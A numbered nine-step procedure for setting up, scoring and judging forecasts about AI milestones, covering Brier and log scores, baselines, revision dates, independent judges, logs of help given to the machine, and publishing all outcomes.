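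1. **Lodge the text.** Publish the questions and forecasts, and give a dated copy to somebody else. Copying errors do creep in: Brooks's entry for the first driverless taxi service said NET 2022 in 2018, but says NET 2021 in his July 2026 table.
2. **Ask for separate numbers.** Each forecaster gives the chance that somebody runs the test, and the chance that a machine passes if they do. For Q3, the forecaster also gives the chance of a pass if Q2 comes true.
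3. **Choose the rules.** Use the Brier score as the main result and report the log score beside it. Allow no forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. For dates, use the CRPS up to the end of 2050.
4. **Fix the baseline.** Write down the midpoint of each range of base rates, and score it as though it were another forecaster.
5. **Record revisions on set dates.** Note every forecast on 31 December each year and average the scores. Compare people only on dates when both had a forecast standing.
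6. **Appoint outside judges.** At least two people with no stake in the result read the evidence separately, in random order and without seeing the forecasts. A third decides if they disagree.
7. **Count hidden help as failure.** The organiser supplies a log of every message sent to the machine during the test. If there is no log, there is no pass.
8. **Wait for the deadline.** Settle a question early only if a machine has met the criteria in full. If an outcome merely looks certain, change the forecast to 1% or 99% and leave the question open.
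9. **Publish everything.** List each question with its outcome, including the tests that nobody ran and the cases on which the judges disagreed.
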